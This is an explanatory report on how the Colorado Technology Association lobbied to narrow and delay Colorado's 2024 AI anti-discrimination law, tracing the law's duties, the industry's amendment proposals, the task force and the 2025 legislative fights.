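# The Colorado Technology Association and its lobbying on the Colorado AI Act

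## The association, its members and the 2024 law

The Colorado Technology Association is a nonprofit trade group in Denver for the state's technology companies. Between 2024 and 2026 it worked to narrow and delay Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), a Colorado law on discrimination by artificial intelligence systems. The law was the most far-reaching AI law any American state had passed, but it never took effect. In August 2025 legislators delayed its start by five months, to the end of June 2026 (CCIA, 2025). In May 2026 they replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), whose main duties begin on January 1, 2027. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) attributed the replacement largely to a group that Governor Jared Polis had convened to make the 2024 Act more workable for business.

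The association shares its initials with the Consumer Technology Association, a separate national body that also fought the 2024 Act.

The Colorado Technology Association began in 1994 as the Colorado Software Association, became the Colorado Software and Internet Association, and took its present name in 2011, according to a January 2017 Colorado Politics profile, *Colorado Technology Association aims to steer state into the future*. Lobbying was one of the association's many activities, and Andrea Young, then its chief executive, talked in the profile mostly about computer science teaching, apprenticeships, broadband and cybersecurity. She also thought compliance requirements could make it harder for smaller companies to get started, which is close to what technology companies argued about AI seven years later.

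The association is small. Cause IQ, a service that compiles nonprofits' tax returns, puts its revenue at $1.99 million in 2023, down from $2.13 million in 2022. Nearly all of it came from programs such as membership, a women-in-tech conference and an annual networking night for technology executives. Built In's *Colorado Technology Association*, an undated company profile, lists seven employees. Cause IQ classes the association as a trade association and says gifts to it are not tax-deductible. It does not give the association's section of the tax code, but the ten comparable groups it lists are all 501(c)(6) organizations, the federal category for business leagues. Cause IQ's summary of the returns has no line for lobbying, so it does not show what the association spent on the AI law.

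In 2017 the association claimed a membership of more than 300 companies and a network of about 15,000 people. Its filing for 2023 lists over 300 members. A May 2026 copy of the board's web page describes the directors, not the full membership, as "collectively representing almost half of all tech employees in the state." Colorado had more than 14,000 technology companies in 2017, so 300 members would have been about 2 percent of them, even if every member had been a technology company. Any influence the association has at the Capitol probably comes more from the size of its members than from their number.

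Brittany Morris Saunders became chief executive on December 11, 2023, four months before the AI bill appeared. She came from Amazon, where she was head of community affairs, and had earlier run a Denver consulting firm and overseen public policy and other areas at the Downtown Denver Partnership, according to BizWest's *Colorado Technology Association appoints new CEO*. Her predecessor, Frannie Matthews, had spent 18 years at IBM, according to BizWest's *Colorado tech group hires Matthews as CEO, president* (2018). Cause IQ still listed Morris Saunders as chief executive in November 2024. There is no sign of a successor since, though the 2026 board list does not name a chief executive.

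### The board and the Policy Council

The Colorado Technology Association's board sets its strategy. The May 2026 copy of the association's *Board of Directors* lists Adams Price of Aptum Capital Advisors as chair. The other members include executives from Oracle, Accenture and Comcast, partners at several law firms, and some public officials, including David Edinger, Colorado's chief information officer, who works in the governor's Office of Information Technology.

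Policy work goes through a separate Policy Council. Its stated goal, in a July 2026 copy of the Colorado Technology Association's *Advocacy* page, is a regulatory environment "that is pro-business and pro-tech." Neither this page nor the May list of directors explains how the council reaches a position or whether the board must approve it. The July page lists Mark Champoux of the law firm Davis Graham, Justin Ging of Atom Computing and Roberta Robinette of Lumen as board members, but the May list includes none of them. They may have joined in between, or one page may be out of date. The July page does not describe Champoux as the association's outside counsel.

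The July roster has 72 names. Eighteen of them, a quarter, represent Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce, Workday or IBM, including five for Meta. Twelve people, most of them from outside lobbying and law firms, are listed with a client's name in parentheses. The roster also includes representatives of Colorado companies such as Guild, Ibotta and Arrow Electronics, as well as Verizon, United Airlines, Eli Lilly, Lockheed Martin, a sheriff's office and a school district.

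The roster dates from two years after the 2024 Act passed, and a council seat gives a company access but not necessarily control, so the roster alone doesn't show that the association lobbied on behalf of the largest technology companies. The companies also took different positions on the bill. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a record of lobbying registrations on the bill, lists Google, Microsoft and Salesforce as seeking amendments and AT&T and TikTok as only monitoring. Verizon had one lobbyist registered as amending from mid-April 2024, while its outside firm, the Trimpa Group, was registered as opposing until May 1 and then switched to amending. Meta and Amazon each had some lobbyists registered as monitoring and others as amending. Workday, which has three people on the 2026 council, had given input on a similar bill in Connecticut, according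 to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024).

The roster is better evidence of how closely the business groups overlap. Nico Probst, who leads Amazon's regional public policy work, sits on the association's council. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Nico Probst Named Chair of Technology Alliance* (2025) announced that in July 2025 he also became chair of that panel, which advises the Chamber, the state's main business lobby, on technology policy. His predecessor as chair, Guillermo Lambarri, represents Visa on the association's council. The association and the Chamber proposed joint amendments to the 2024 Act in December 2024, but because they share so many people, their agreement counts for less than agreement between two independent bodies would.

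A newer group, Founded Colorado, launched in October 2026 with a letter from the venture capitalist Brad Feld, which MATR's *Today a group of us launched Founded Colorado* (2026) reposted. Feld wrote that the fight over the 2024 Act had convinced several founders that no policy group spoke only for companies based in the state. That fairly describes a gap the association leaves, given who sits on its council. The new group competes with the association to represent Colorado companies, but the two are not opponents. Bryan Leach of Ibotta and Bijal Shah of Guild are on Founded Colorado's board, and both companies had people on the association's council in July 2026.

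### The 2024 Act, through one job application

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classifies software as a high-risk AI system if it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. Consequential decisions include those on hiring, lending, housing, insurance, health care, education, and legal and essential government services. The threshold for a substantial factor is low, since an output qualifies if it comes from an AI system, assists in the decision and could alter the outcome. If a Denver employer uses software to score job applications, the law therefore still covers the software when a recruiter looks at the score and then makes up her own mind.

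The Act addresses algorithmic discrimination, which it defines as unlawful differential treatment or impact, on a ground such as age, race, sex or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. In the example, the developer, which built the software, and the deployer, which is the employer, both have a duty of reasonable care to protect the applicant from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of this discrimination.

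The developer must give the employer documentation on the software's purpose and limits, the kinds of data used to train it, how the developer tested it for discrimination, and how people should use and monitor it. The developer must also publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it manages their risks. If it learns from its own testing, or from a credible report by the employer, that the software has caused discrimination, it must tell the attorney general and every deployer it knows of within 90 days. It does not have to disclose trade secrets.

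The employer has more duties. It must run a risk-management program, complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, check annually that the software is not discriminating, and describe its systems on its website. If it discovers discrimination, it must report it to the attorney general within 90 days. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time employees can skip the program, the assessments and the website statement, provided it has not trained the software on its own data, keeps to the uses the developer intended and passes on the developer's assessment. It must still use reasonable care and give applicants the notices.

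In the first notice, given before the decision, the employer must tell the applicant that it is using the software and for what purpose, describe the software in plain language and provide contact details. In the second, given if it rejects her, it must state the principal reasons, including how much and in what way the score contributed, what type of data the software processed and where the data came from. She can correct wrong personal data and appeal, and a human must review the appeal if that is technically feasible.

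She cannot sue under the Act, which only the attorney general can enforce, but she keeps any claim she has under other law, such as existing discrimination law. If the attorney general sues, a business that has followed the Act's requirements is presumed to have used reasonable care, though that presumption can be rebutted. The business also has a defense if it discovered and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. This defense is weaker than a right to cure, which would give the business a set period to fix an alleged violation before any penalty. To use the defense, the business has to find the problem itself, and it carries the burden of proof.

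### Four weeks in the legislature

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, with four weeks of the session left. In a statement in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez’s Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that many systems "have biases baked in" that could distort hiring and housing decisions. He had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on matching bills that other states or Congress could copy.

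The association's lobbying firm, Capitol Solutions, registered on the bill on April 18 with the position "amending." TechNet, a national technology lobby, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also registered as amending, while the Consumer Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce registered as opposing. The association's formal position was therefore milder than that of several allies, though the label is only weak evidence of its views. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reported that many technology companies had moved from opposing the bill to amending it, but almost all still worried that leading the nation in reporting rules would scare entrepreneurs away.

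The bill cleared its first Senate committee on April 24 by three votes to two. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Michael McReynolds of the governor's Office of Information Technology offered support for a task force that would include industry and work out a bill. Organized labor thought the bill was too weak, because companies would report their own discrimination and no government or independent body would test their systems. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO told Fortune (2024) that this gave companies "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer." The attorney general's office also feared that the bill had too few guardrails.

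Jon Nordmark of Iterate.ai, an AI company, and Patrick Geselbracht of Slalom, a consulting firm, spoke for the association when the bill reached a House committee on May 4. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists both as testifying "to amend," on a panel with McReynolds and TechNet's Ruthie Barko, but does not record their arguments. The committee adopted two amendments and passed the bill by seven votes to four.

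The Senate passed the bill 23–11 on May 3 and the House passed it 41–22 on May 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Senate accepted the House's changes the same day and passed the bill again, 28–7. By then Connecticut's governor had threatened to veto the sister bill, which died, and Rodriguez had to choose between dropping his own bill and proceeding without Connecticut. He proceeded despite calls, including from Polis's administration, to settle for a task force.

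On May 7, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) listed the Consumer Technology Association among those urging him to reject it, and the Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill* also reported that technology groups were pressing for a veto. It is unclear whether the Colorado Technology Association joined them.

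### A signature with reservations

Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, and attached a letter listing his doubts. He criticized the bill's "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition; he preferred federal regulation. His most specific legal objection was that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one worked by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent." He asked legislators to reexamine that approach before the law took effect in February 2026.

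The contrast is somewhat exaggerated in the job applicant's case. Federal employment law already covered some unintended discrimination under the doctrine of disparate impact, and the Act covered only unlawful treatment or impact. For her, the Act mostly added duties that applied before anyone had suffered harm. Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of the Denver company Thumper.ai, came closer to describing this change when he asked Colorado Newsline whether the state was moving from actual discrimination to "the risk of discrimination before it happens."

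A week after the signing, sixteen organizations sent Polis a joint letter, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). They thanked him for his reservations, complained that the bill had passed in less than four weeks with most of their concerns unaddressed, and asked for a task force to revisit it. The signatories included TechNet, the Colorado Hospital Association and CCIA. The Colorado Technology Association is not listed among them.

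On June 13, 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published an open letter promising to revise the law before it took effect, a broader commitment than the industry had asked for. They said they would narrow the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones, focus regulation on developers rather than on smaller companies using AI inside other firms' software, and look for ways to help early-stage companies. They would also replace proactive disclosure with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact.

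The 2024 Act let the job applicant appeal to the employer and, where feasible, have a human review the decision. One promise in the letter would have replaced that appeal with a right to bring the matter to the attorney general. The Act's sponsor and the two officials who would have to carry it out also said they were open to delaying it, although it was still more than nineteen months from taking effect.

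## The changes it sought to the duties against algorithmic discrimination

The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024; "the December 2024 proposals") is the fullest record of what the association wanted. The 17-page draft, dated December 20, 2024, rewrites the 2024 Act section by section and gives a reason for each change. The lawyer Mark Champoux presented it that day for all three groups to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force (the task force), which was reviewing the Act before the 2025 legislative session. Morris Saunders was a member of the task force. Because the draft was joint, it does not show which requests mattered most to the association and which came from its partners.

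Champoux's slides, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024), rank the requests for the three groups together. The five "key proposals" were narrower definitions, a report to the attorney general in place of the consumer's appeal, a right to cure, an end to mandatory self-reporting, and disclosure to the attorney general only when there was reasonable cause to investigate. A later start date was further down, under "other proposals," although the legislature granted a delay first.

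### Which decisions and systems the law would cover

The 2024 Act covered decisions with a material effect on "employment or an employment opportunity." The three groups wanted to limit this to hiring, promotion, termination and pay. Under their wording, housing would have meant only buying or renting a primary residence, and education only access, admission or enrollment at an institution. They argued that the Act's broader terms were vague and had caused uncertainty about its scope. The change would have kept the protection for job applicants, but employees denied training because of a software decision might have lost it.

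The proposed definition of a high-risk AI system was a bigger threat to job applicants. The Act already excluded software intended for a "narrow procedural task" or for detecting patterns in past decisions. The groups also wanted to exclude software that improves the result of a completed human activity, and software that performs "a preparatory task to an assessment that is relevant to a consequential decision." They said this would make the scope clearer. But an employer could argue that scoring applications is only preparatory whenever a recruiter makes the assessment afterward. If that argument succeeded, the law would not cover the software, and applicants would receive no notice. The nonprofit Consumer Reports had already called the exclusion for narrow procedural tasks a loophole because the Act did not define the term.

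The groups also wanted to add "other internal business operations tools" to a list of exempt technologies. That phrase could describe much hiring software, although under the Act a listed technology lost its exemption if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

They had not settled on a new definition of "substantial factor" itself. Champoux listed it and exceptions for small businesses as subject to further review.

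The Act treated a bank as compliant if its regulator's rules on high-risk systems were at least as strict as the Act's. The groups wanted to exempt any creditor subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, regardless of its regulator's rules. They pointed out that lending models already face federal oversight and anti-bias requirements. Read literally, their wording exempted all of a creditor's activities, not just its lending, so a bank could also have ignored the Act when it screened job applicants.

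### What developers and deployers would owe

The groups wanted to define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law, which they said would be more consistent and less vague than the Act's "unlawful differential treatment or impact." The Act already required the treatment or impact to be unlawful, so the change would mainly have ruled out the argument that the Act had created a new standard.

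The groups sought a larger change to the duty of reasonable care, which covered known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks. They wanted to limit it to known risks. They complained that developers had to predict how customers would use their systems. This overstated the duty of care, because the Colorado General Assembly had already limited developers' duty to risks from "intended and contracted uses." The complaint was fairer about the paperwork, in which developers had to describe reasonably foreseeable uses. If a vendor never checks how its scoring treats older applicants, it may not know of a risk that any competent test would have revealed, and a duty limited to known risks would not cover that risk.

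The groups also wanted compliance with the statute to be conclusive proof that a business had used reasonable care, instead of creating a presumption that the attorney general could rebut. The attorney general would then have had to show that the business broke a specific requirement, even if it had clearly been careless in some other way. An employer that followed a recognized risk framework would have been presumed to meet the rules on risk management.

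The groups proposed ending employers' duty to report discrimination they discovered, arguing that making a company report itself "may be legally problematic." They did not explain why. A better argument would have been that the duty penalizes diligence, since an employer that tests its software thoroughly will find more to report than one that barely tests it. The groups also proposed that developers no longer have to give the attorney general information without being asked, though developers would apparently still have had to warn deployers.

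The groups also wanted to require the attorney general to have reasonable cause to suspect a violation before demanding a company's documentation, a condition the Act did not set. They said their version matched other compliance regimes, in which businesses keep records and hand them over once an investigation begins. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised something similar in June 2024, and Champoux put their statement at the start of his slides.

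The proposed right to cure would have required the attorney general to send the business a notice describing the alleged violation and the remedy, and would have allowed a lawsuit only if the business failed to fix the violation within 90 days. The groups said earlier versions of the bill had included such a right, and that a novel law should encourage compliance rather than punish businesses acting in good faith for technical failures. But their proposal did not limit the right to technical failures or to businesses acting in good faith. An employer could have used it after people had lost jobs because of its software, and could have avoided a lawsuit by repairing the software, unless the attorney general's notice required more.

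The groups wanted the attorney general to be able to make rules that implement the Act's requirements but not rules that add to them. They cited Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far legislators can hand their lawmaking power to officials, and wrote in one place that open-ended rulemaking "could be" unconstitutional and in another that it "would be." They also wanted to protect "confidential or proprietary information" as well as trade secrets, and to move the start date from February 1, 2026 to February 1, 2027, though they gave no reason for the extra year. The Act already banned private lawsuits, and the groups left that ban in place.

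### What the rejected applicant would have received

The groups would have replaced the applicant's appeal with a chance to report her concerns to the attorney general. They also appear to have proposed removing the explanation she would receive and her right to correct wrong data, but they gave a reason only for removing the appeal. The comparison below assumes that the software would still count as high-risk.

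| | 2024 Act | December 2024 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice of the software, its purpose and how to contact the employer | The same |
| After the rejection | The main reasons, the score's role, and the type and source of the data | A statement that AI was a substantial factor, and which system it was |
| Wrong personal data | A chance to correct it | Apparently nothing |
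| Challenging the decision | An appeal to the employer, with human review if feasible | A report to the attorney general |
| Suing under the Act | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The groups argued that the attorney general could use such reports to spot trends among companies, industries and systems, and so decide what to investigate. This might help later applicants more than scattered appeals would, but for an applicant who filed a report, it is a poor substitute for an appeal. The attorney general would have had to set up procedures to review reports, but nobody would have had to reconsider the applicant's case. The applicant would also have had less to report, since she would not know what data the software had used or how much the score had counted.

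### The case for the changes

The best argument for the proposals is that businesses need to know in advance what the law requires of them. A developer may sell the same scoring software to hundreds of employers, each with its own data and cutoff. Chamber of Progress (2024), another technology trade group, told legislators that it is not always possible to pinpoint the source of a discriminatory outcome, which may be the training data or the person who approves the decision. On that view, it is unfair to hold a developer responsible for risks it did not know about and may not control. An employer that has done everything the statute lists can also reasonably ask to be told that it has complied, rather than finding out in court.

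The proposals would also have left other discrimination law unchanged. If the software illegally screened out the applicant, she could still bring any claim she had against the employer, and neither the right to cure nor the new standard of care was meant to affect that claim.

These arguments are strongest for the duty of care and weakest for the notices, because an employer does not have to predict anything to know which score it used and where the data came from.

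### The coalition's answer

Thirteen labor, civil-rights and consumer groups had published their own letter ten days earlier, according to EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024). The signatories included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and the Consumer Federation of America, which posted the text (2024). They wanted to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the requirements for notices, impact assessments, explanations and human appeals, and the attorney general's rulemaking power. The association and its partners wanted to narrow or remove nearly all of these.

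The coalition also wanted the law to go further. Its slides for the task force, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, objected that a duty of care is weaker than ordinary discrimination law, which prohibits discrimination even when the employer was careful. The coalition proposed banning the sale or use of discriminatory systems and requiring companies to test whether their software measures anything relevant to the job and to check for violations of labor and consumer law. Applicants would learn which personal characteristics the software assessed and how. The coalition also wanted explanations to be useful, and pointed to Minnesota's privacy law, under which people can learn what they might have done to get a different decision.

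The coalition wanted individuals and local district attorneys to be able to sue. The 2024 Act made a violation an unfair trade practice, but the coalition complained that the Act also took away consumers' usual right to sue over one. The coalition would have narrowed the Act's existing defense for cured violations to inadvertent ones that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered. The business groups' version had no such limits.

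Labor and consumer groups had opposed the original bill, and many of the provisions that industry disliked were already compromises. The original bill, for example, had let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary." Consumer groups refused to accept this, and the legislature settled on an exemption for trade secrets alone, which required companies to notify the consumer when they used it. The coalition also warned that if the business groups reopened that provision, it would push to remove the exemption completely. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the bill's main sponsors, gave a similar account of the bargaining in Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination* (2024), saying the sponsors had to balance the bill's benefits against opposition from technology companies that wanted less regulation.

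The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (February 2025) described agreement on the definition of "consequential decision" as achievable but found firm disagreement on the duty of care, the right to appeal, the right to cure and the definition of "substantial factor."

### Whether existing discrimination law is enough

Business groups often argued that existing law already covered the harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained to Polis that nobody had done a comprehensive analysis of regulatory gaps before the bill appeared. Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025, evidently a misprint for 2024), a letter to the task force, argued that Colorado's civil rights protections already apply to algorithms and that legislators should close any loopholes sector by sector. The association and its partners took a more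 moderate position. They tied the definition of discrimination to existing law but kept notices before and after the decision.

The two sides disagreed more about who would learn of illegal discrimination than about what is illegal. The coalition itself cited a Supreme Court ruling from about 50 years ago to show that discrimination does not require intent. So an employer may already be breaking the law if its scoring software screens out older applicants without good reason. But a rejected applicant who does not know that software scored her has little reason to suspect that it discriminated. To show that a practice disadvantages a group, she would also need to know how other applicants fared, and she usually sees only her own rejection.

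The coalition argued that companies have good reasons to avoid disclosure, because automated decisions are unpopular, disclosure invites regulators' attention, and a company may not want outsiders to learn that its tool works badly. It also said that if a company decides for itself that its software falls outside the law, it discloses nothing, so nobody outside the company knows enough to challenge the decision.

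The coalition's main evidence came from New York City, which requires employers to commission independent bias audits of some hiring software and publish them. Researchers at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab found low compliance, and Colorado Public Radio reported that companies had generally decided their tools were not covered. The coalition blamed weak enforcement and a definition that covers only software that replaces or dominates human judgment. This is good evidence that a narrow definition leads to little disclosure. It does not show how much illegal discrimination went undetected, which is hard to measure without disclosure.

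Business groups can reasonably reply that an applicant rejected by a biased recruiter usually gets no explanation either, and Chamber of Progress argued that people deserve equal protection online and offline. The coalition answered that one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or even millions of people. Software is also easier to disclose than a recruiter's prejudice, because an employer knows that it bought a scoring tool, while a recruiter may not recognize his own bias.

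The coalition has the better argument on notice. Existing law may be adequate as a prohibition, but it depends on victims and officials learning that there is something to investigate. The December 2024 proposals would have met part of this objection, because applicants would have been told that AI was a substantial factor and which system was used. But the exclusion for preparatory tasks could have undone that, because the employer would have been the first to decide whether it applied. The attorney general would have had few other ways to discover a wrong decision, since he would have received no self-reports and could have requested records only with reasonable cause.

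Relying on existing law also leaves open who is responsible. A bill in August 2025 would have required AI systems to comply with the state's consumer protection and anti-discrimination acts, and companies to disclose some uses of AI. According to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session* (2025), its technology panel wanted even this bill amended because of how it worded the responsibilities of developers and deployers.

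### The overlap with privacy law

Colorado already had some rules on automated decisions. The Colorado Privacy Act, a 2021 law, lets consumers opt out of profiling "in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects" (Colorado General Assembly, *C.R.S. Section 6-1-1306*). The 2024 Act required deployers to tell people about this opt-out where it applied, but did not create a second one.

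The opt-out does not apply to job applicants, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Privacy Act* excludes anyone acting "as a job applicant" from its definition of a consumer. The state's rule on profiling notices, the Colorado Department of Law's *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.03*, nevertheless includes employment opportunities in its list of significant decisions. Someone applying for an apartment could therefore use the opt-out if the privacy law covered the landlord, but someone applying for a job with the same landlord could not. The 2024 Act defined a consumer as a Colorado resident, so its notices and appeal filled this gap for job applicants.

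The Colorado Department of Law (2022) took written comments on its draft privacy rules and held three stakeholder sessions in November 2022. It is unclear whether the association took part.

Businesses could also fairly complain that the overlap duplicated paperwork. The Privacy Act requires companies to assess the risks of certain profiling, and a Colorado General Assembly committee amendment to the privacy bill listed unlawful disparate impact among those risks. A landlord covered by both laws could therefore have to assess the same tenant-screening software twice. The 2024 Act already avoided much of this duplication by accepting an impact assessment done for another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect." The December 2024 proposals would have extended this rule to other documentation and to developers. That would have saved some companies work with little harm to consumers,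 provided the other law required similar information. It would have helped an employer screening job applicants less, because the Privacy Act does not require employers to assess how they profile applicants.

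## The campaign to delay the law, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024 the Colorado Technology Association asked legislators to delay the start of the 2024 Act by a year, to February 2027. By the following summer a delay had become its main demand, and it eventually got one of five months.

### The task force

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had 26 members and met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Rodriguez chaired it, with Titone as vice chair. Its members included Morris Saunders, Ruthie Barko of TechNet and Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose three groups were behind the December 2024 proposals that the task force assessed. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports also had representatives on it. Business groups had complained in 2024 that the bill passed too quickly for legislators to deal with their concerns. This time Amazon,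 Google, Salesforce, Microsoft and IBM gave presentations, as did smaller Colorado companies such as Ibotta.

In its February 2025 report, the task force found apparent consensus on only a handful of "relatively minor" changes, which it did not list. It thought its members could agree, given more time, on which decisions the law should cover, which technologies to exempt, what documentation developers should provide and when deployers should assess their systems. Other questions depended on one another. For example, agreement on how to define algorithmic discrimination depended on what companies would have to do to prevent it.

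Besides the duty of care, the appeal, the right to cure and "substantial factor," members disagreed firmly about trade secrets, the small-business exemption, the attorney general's rulemaking power and, "potentially," the start date. A delay was therefore a difficult compromise. It would give industry another chance to change the law and give consumer groups nothing in return.

The three business groups kept working together and held a joint briefing for technology companies on April 1, 2025. The speaker was Mark Champoux, whom the Colorado Technology Association's *AI Tech Affairs Briefing* (2025) describes as the association's adviser on AI legislation. In the same document, the association said it and its partners had been pressing the task force, Rodriguez, the governor's office and the attorney general's office for changes to the law.

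### Senate Bill 25-318

Rodriguez introduced a bill to revise the Act on April 28, nine days before the session ended. The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reported that the bill would have ended proactive reporting of risks, narrowed the right to appeal, clarified the protection of trade secrets and exempted small businesses from more of the rules. An automated summary in Colorado Capitol Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) describes the bill as limiting the definition of algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing law. In December, the association and its partners had asked for versions of most of these changes.

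Critics still found the bill inadequate. It gave businesses seven days to cure a violation, while the December 2024 proposals had asked for 90. Barko said the definition of "substantial factor" remained too vague, and her members had hoped to limit it to decisions that no human reviewed. Job applicants would then have lost much of the law's protection, because an employer could have avoided the law by having a recruiter look at an applicant's score. Barko and the Colorado Bankers Association also wanted an exemption for fraud detection software. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), other critics thought the list of consequential decisions was still too broad and the required monitoring was not technically feasible.

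Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO told the Senate committee on May 5 that labor and its allies had given business 90 percent of what it wanted. That was probably an exaggeration, given how much remained in dispute over "substantial factor," the right to cure and the start date. But the bill had moved a long way toward industry's position, and labor still heard that it had not conceded enough.

The association took a harder line at that hearing than some of its partners. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists four people, including Morris Saunders and Jon Nordmark, as testifying against the bill on the association's behalf. TechNet testified to amend it, and the AFL-CIO was neutral. It is not entirely clear what the association opposed, because Rodriguez had begun by hinting that he might replace the whole bill with a delay of the law from February to April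 2026.

The same day, Polis, Weiser and others sent a letter asking for a delay. They argued that "more time is needed to continue important stakeholder work," according to the National Law Review. In his own statement to the committee, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), Weiser called the bill inadequate and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it before the session ended.

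Weiser's support was valuable to the association because he would have had to enforce the law, and he warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge." But he wanted a different law from the association. He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose their use of AI, while developers did the impact assessments, with an exemption for startups. That would have been better for a small employer that buys hiring software than for the large software companies on the association's Policy Council.

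Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed delaying the Act to January 1, 2027, close to what the association wanted. The committee rejected his amendment four to three. Rodriguez then asked his colleagues to kill his own bill, and they did, five to two. He said he had realized a couple of weeks earlier that the bill was not reaching a consensus. A last attempt to postpone the Act before the session ended also failed, after what Michael Simon, writing in Business Law Today, called a filibuster by Titone.

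Morris Saunders then said the association was focused on extending the start date "to at least 2027" to allow time to address its "serious concerns." Titone replied that the industry was "more interested in trying to get the law to go away altogether." Brandon Richard reported both remarks in *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado’s AI law as Congress weighs ban*. The December 2024 proposals only partly support Titone's claim, since they would have kept the law and some of its notices while removing much of what she had voted for. The request for a delay doesn't settle the question, because a business that wanted no law at all would have made the same request.

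### The August 2025 special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap, and put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez had wanted to leave it until 2026. The mayors of Denver, Aurora and Colorado Springs, who are a Democrat, a Republican and an independent, had urged legislators to stop the Act from taking effect as planned, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025).

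Legislators introduced four competing bills.

| Bill | What it would have done to the 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 25B-004 | Replaced it with narrower rules on disclosure | Became a delay to June 30, 2026, and passed |
| House Bill 25B-1008 | Replaced it with a duty to disclose AI and with existing consumer and discrimination law, from January 2027 | Shrank to a delay to October 1, 2026, and failed |
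| House Bill 25B-1009 | Limited it to employment and public safety, and delayed it to August 2027 | Failed in committee |
| Senate Bill 25B-008 | Repealed it and relied on existing law | Failed in committee |

TechNet's Andrew Wood called House Bill 25B-1008 "a big step in the right direction." The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's technology panel wanted changes to that bill and to Rodriguez's Senate Bill 25B-004, and monitored the other two bills.

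Rodriguez's bill kept the rights that EPIC, a privacy group, considered most important. A rejected job applicant would have been told that software played a part in the decision, received an explanation and been able to correct wrong data. At the first hearing, 26 people spoke for the bill, most of them from consumer, disability, labor and civil-rights groups. Morris Saunders and Adams Price, listed as the association's board chair in 2026, testified in favor of amending it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). So did two state agencies, the Office of Information Technology and the economic development office.

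Three of the other witnesses were less independent of the association than they looked, because they had represented it in May. Nordmark and Annette Quintana now appeared for their own companies, and Michelle Bourgeois for an association of school executives. They may well have had separate concerns, since schools would also have had to comply, but their appearances do not show that opposition had spread since the spring.

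By Sunday night, August 24, consumer advocates, unions and some technology companies had a tentative deal. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the deal collapsed on Monday morning, mainly over liability. Rodriguez's late amendment would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so either could have had to pay an entire claim. It also removed a safe harbor for some companies.

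If hiring software discriminated, its developer might therefore have had to pay for harm that the employer caused by setting a bad cutoff. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reported critics' objection that developers do not deal with applicants directly. The Colorado Chamber added that no other state had such a rule. These are serious objections, especially without the safe harbor. But business groups had also argued that it is often hard to tell whether the developer or the employer caused a discriminatory result. If so, without joint liability, the applicant could bear the risk of that uncertainty while the two companies blamed each other.

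Rodriguez complained that the industry had turned against the compromise "overnight" and would rather go back to the 2024 Act. In the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation*, Furman said that the Chamber and the association had negotiated in good faith, but that "certain groups" wanted a liability system that would raise legal risks for all businesses. The association's own positions on the liability clause and on House Bill 25B-1008 are not on record.

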